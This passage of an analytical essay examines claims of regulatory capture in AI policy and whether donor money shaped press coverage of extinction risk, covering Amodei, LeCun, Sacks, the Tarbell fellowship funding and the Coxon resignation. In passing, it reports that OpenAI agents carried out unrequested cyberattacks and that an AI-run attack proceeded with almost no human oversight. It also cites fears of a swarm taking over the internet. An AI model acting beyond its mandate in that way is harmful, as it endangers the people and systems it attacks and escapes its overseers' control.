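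One former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks the government to write the company's existing practices into law. This costs the company little and forces competitors to catch up. The description could apply to Anthropic's support for SB 53, since Anthropic already published safety plans.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in the incident involving the company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

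He proposed three steps. First, frontier AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, though he acknowledged that some forms of this coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

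The legal difficulty is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Critics on the left and right thought a cartel was forming. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending they needed one. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was the wrong word because big business had originated the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejected President Trump's view that AI needed no regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

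Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, so the legal obstacle was not a pretense. But the suspicion is also reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead could benefit if all developers slowed down together, and Amodei wrote that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

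The plan would hurt customers in a different way from the $20 million license. It targets frontier companies, so it would not burden start-ups with high fixed costs, but the leaders could stop competing so hard to improve their products. A government could reduce this danger by setting the limits itself. The leaders would also take a risk, because any company outside the agreement could catch up.

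Anthropic has accepted some of the burden of the rules it proposes before its rivals have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation that would require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. This makes a pure bluff less likely, but it also fits the staffer's description of a company that wants its own practices to become law.

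### LeCun and Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied the same month that SB 53 spared smaller companies, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The argument about customers is only partly convincing, since a company can want start-ups as customers but not as competitors.

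LeCun joined in the following month, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

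Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026 and also argued that a federal agency, which he called a "DMV for AI", would create long approval queues and handicap America against China. This objection is stronger because it would hold even if Amodei were sincere. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that large chains can follow more easily. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so AI has fewer competitors to lose.

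By October 2026 LeCun was instead calling Amodei "completely deluded", and he said that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In November he returned to his older accusation that Amodei was hyping the danger to get open models banned.

A man who wrongly believes that open models could kill everyone might still lobby cleverly to restrict them, and his company might profit. In Yandle's terms, he would be both Baptist and bootlegger. But he couldn't be completely deluded about the danger and also be deliberately exaggerating it, because he would believe in it. LeCun's remark about marketing also weakens the popular theory that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. It weakens the capture theory less, since a company might accept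 bad publicity in return for favorable rules.

### The accusers' interests

The people who make these accusations also have interests. LeCun left Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs, which is building AI models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Sacks, Andreessen and Ng are investors. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Jensen Huang rallied companies behind the July letter. He runs Nvidia, which sells chips to people who train and run AI models of every kind. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, and their examples include statements by Andreessen and LeCun.

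Andreessen argues for discounting the statements of researchers who are "paid to be doomers." The same rule applies to the optimism of an investor whose returns depend on AI companies growing without restriction. Applying it fairly would exclude most of the prominent voices on both sides and leave mainly academics, many of whom take the risk seriously.

A motive is a good reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't show that the person is wrong. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, while it was developing substitutes to sell. DuPont had a commercial motive, but CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer. Andreessen partly concedes this point in his essay, writing that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives" and that the Baptists are sometimes right.

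Whether the accusation of capture is correct also depends on how dangerous AI is, a question the accusation often replaces. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public interest. A costly testing law would harm the public if powerful AI were as safe as LeCun believes, but the same law might be well worth having if powerful AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, even if the law made Anthropic richer.

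## Has money shaped press coverage of AI extinction?

In his essay for a16z, Andreessen complained that believers in killer AI were getting a "suddenly stratospheric amount of media coverage". He said that universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets were among those who pay people to attack AI, and that safety researchers were "paid to be doomers". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. LeCun made a similar charge while he was at Meta. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes him as saying that "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" fund a "relatively small number of radicals" with major influence on policymakers.

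Donors can pay the people reporters quote or the reporters themselves. Public records document many of these payments, but there is much less evidence about how they affect news coverage.

### Who pays the people quoted?

Critics most often point to Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up to manage the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has close links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded much work on AI risk. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* attributes the spread of hundreds of organizations devoted to existential risk from AI to Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who has since been convicted of fraud. It criticizes reporters for rarely mentioning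 the three men.

Donors also pay for policy staff. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) cites a 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which funded fellows working on AI in Democratic senators' offices. So LeCun was right that wealthy donors have bought some access to policymakers.

But the people quoted in AI news mostly work for technology companies. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations, the category that would include most donor-funded safety groups. An older study of British coverage, the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence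 dominated by industry, and industry sources*, found that a third of articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Some technology employees warn of extinction and others dismiss the idea, so these counts don't measure the balance of opinion, but they make it unlikely that donors were paying most of the people quoted.

### Who pays the reporters?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters, most of them early in their careers, to cover AI at established newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time, NBC News and The Verge. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an appeal to donors, describes plans for 20 fellows in 2026 and a goal of raising another $6.4 million.

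AI companies give money to newsrooms too. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, since 2023 and renewed that support in July 2026. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) describes a program at big-city newspapers that OpenAI and Microsoft backed. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* gives a later and higher figure for Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to the Tarbell fellowship than the foundation's original announcement did.

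| Giver | Recipient | Sum | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Tarbell fellowship | $575,000 in 2023, later increased to $999,000 | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |
| Future of Life Institute | Tarbell Center | Between $100,000 and $1 million | Washington Examiner |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tarbell Center | Between $100,000 and $1 million | Washington Examiner |
| Open Philanthropy | The Argument, a center-left outlet | $1 million | Washington Examiner |
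| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million in 2023, then $5 million and $3 million in credits from 2026 | Nieman Lab; Axios |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, among the backers | Lenfest Institute's newspaper program | $10 million in total | Nieman Lab |

OpenAI's gifts are larger than the Tarbell grants in the table, but they mainly help newsrooms use AI. Tarbell's money pays people to report on AI, so it can influence coverage more directly.

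Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates its donors from its fellows' work and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company confirmed that their own editors supervise the fellows. Coefficient Giving said it was not involved in coverage decisions. Transformer, which Tarbell runs and Coefficient Giving mainly funds, publishes a similar policy in *Editorial standards and ethics*.

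The firewall came under scrutiny in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained to NBC about the reporter's funding, but not about the reporting itself, and NBC added a disclosure. NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start, but OpenAI's complaint gives no reason to think the story was wrong.

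A donor may have more influence over who gets to write about AI than over individual stories, which an editorial firewall can protect. Open Philanthropy's note on the 2023 grant lists it under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". That is a movement's goal, and a newspaper would not normally hire a reporter to further it. Tarbell replies that it selects applicants for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not for ideology.

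The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Most of its examples concern present harms, such as chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centers. The review didn't compare the fellows with other reporters at the same outlets, who may have covered the same topics at the time because they were major AI stories. That comparison could show whether the fellowship changes coverage. Without it, the suspicion that it does is reasonable but unproven.

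### How much AI news concerns extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. They used an AI model to find the 16,312 that reported negative effects and to sort those effects into categories. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of these 16,312 articles. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of all the articles collected.

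Less than 3% is a small share, but the figure covers almost three years, and the share may have been much higher around June 2023, when Andreessen was writing. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, and the model sorted articles with only moderate accuracy. Their existential category also included loss of control leading to war, so extinction alone would have a smaller share.

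Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, examined 12,385 articles from six countries and found a related pattern in American news. In coverage of safety and failures, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humanity, while left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails. These findings count against the view that extinction coverage is the work of left-wing donors.

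Leading American newspapers may be more restrained than Andreessen suggests. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent dailies, found that their tone was cautious and that they emphasized everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

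Some critics who don't want to speed AI up object to the coverage because they think it distracts from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

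The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and people still rated AI as more capable of causing those harms than extinction, and the harms as more likely.

The second experiment did give a hint that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would pass by chance even if headlines had no effect. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the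 drop, so chance is a plausible explanation.

These experiments measure what individuals think after reading a few headlines. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects in newsrooms and legislatures, where space and time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention.

### Coxon's resignation

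On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked for over two years, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Coxon's thread had over 110 million views when Axios covered it that week. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that it had 173 million by September 25. Television interviews and weeks of news coverage followed.

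Lichtenberg noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that Coxon's message was not new. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks the message spread because the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had already made the public more uneasy, and because fear is the simplest story to sell.

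Lambert also thinks there was some planning. Coxon arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects, without direct evidence, that Coxon asked safety advocacy groups to share the thread. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and says it is normal practice. He doubts that anyone involved expected the thread to spread so widely.

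If Lambert is right, donors may have helped a little by paying for groups that were ready to amplify the thread. But donors had funded such groups for years while earlier warnings drew much less attention, so their money is a poor explanation for the sudden jump. It seems more important that the warning came from inside a leading company and that a senior colleague who still worked there backed it.

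Commercial money did not keep the story out of the press either. The Journal broke the news of a resignation that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic, even though its parent company, News Corp, had sold OpenAI access to its articles in 2024. The Journal said that deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, far more than any sum in the table.

The coverage had faults. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon's post as vague and lacking documents or specific examples for regulators to act on. Sharp (2026) wrote in *Some of All Fears* that people should treat the frontier AI community as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He pointed out that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI considered GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, too dangerous to release. This is a fair reason for reporters to be wary, although OpenAI was mainly worried about fake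 text, not extinction.

The episode did change what the public was thinking about. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than it had in the previous year. But Axios reported that Americans had already long been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers. In 2023, Andreessen said that ordinary people were mostly happy with technology, and that the press, nonprofits and other elites were waging a "demoralization campaign" against the people who build it (Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*). The Axios report doesn't fit this account very well, because people can resent a higher power bill without being prompted by the press.

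### Critics who want more regulation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, also thinks the press gives extinction too much attention. But he is not an accelerationist. In October 2026 he told Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

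Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), addressed to the CNN presenter who had interviewed him. He defended Coxon against false claims about his career and considered him a credible witness to what people at the two companies believe. But he said Coxon had no special knowledge of how a machine might exterminate humanity, and that the media rarely distinguished between the two.

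Marcus called the people who warn of extinction "fabulous at getting publicity" and at raising money. He thinks their warnings have mostly enriched the frontier companies, because investors hear that AI could kill everyone and conclude that it must be powerful. Andreessen complains of nearly the opposite, that the coverage threatens the industry. Both effects could occur at once, but Marcus gives little evidence that the warnings, rather than the companies' products and revenue, attracted the investment.

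In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that journalists had devoted so much space to Coxon and Hubinger and so little to where their claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years teaching the public to defer to it in this way. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies, which he says flood the public with potential future risks, with the tobacco companies that once sowed doubt about the harms of smoking.

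Barakat's count supports Ball on one point, since it shows that at least one leading newspaper relied heavily on people inside the industry. To do better, reporters would still have to take the warnings seriously, because many researchers outside the companies share the concern. But they could ask people how they arrived at their estimates of the risk, whether 10% or zero.

### The backlash and its backers

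In September, President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's post saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". By then many accounts on X were attacking Coxon and AI safety groups, often alleging that donors had bought the whole campaign.

Tyler Johnston examined these attacks for the newsletter Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine themes, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". Posts on each theme rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that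 oppose AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz helps to fund one of these groups, Leading the Future.

Johnston's evidence is enough to show that people with money at stake helped spread the charge that money was behind the warnings. It is much weaker on whether they coordinated, because dramatic news makes opponents post more even without a plan. He searched for particular arguments and then studied the accounts that made them most, so his sample can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. AI tools may also have missed posts or misread sarcasm. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype.

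Johnston has taken a side in this debate himself. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize warnings about AI and that they deserve skepticism too.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Andreessen's firm is therefore paying for political persuasion on a much larger scale than the Tarbell grants. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, but his figure includes safety research and seems to cover many years, so it can't be compared directly with campaign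 money.
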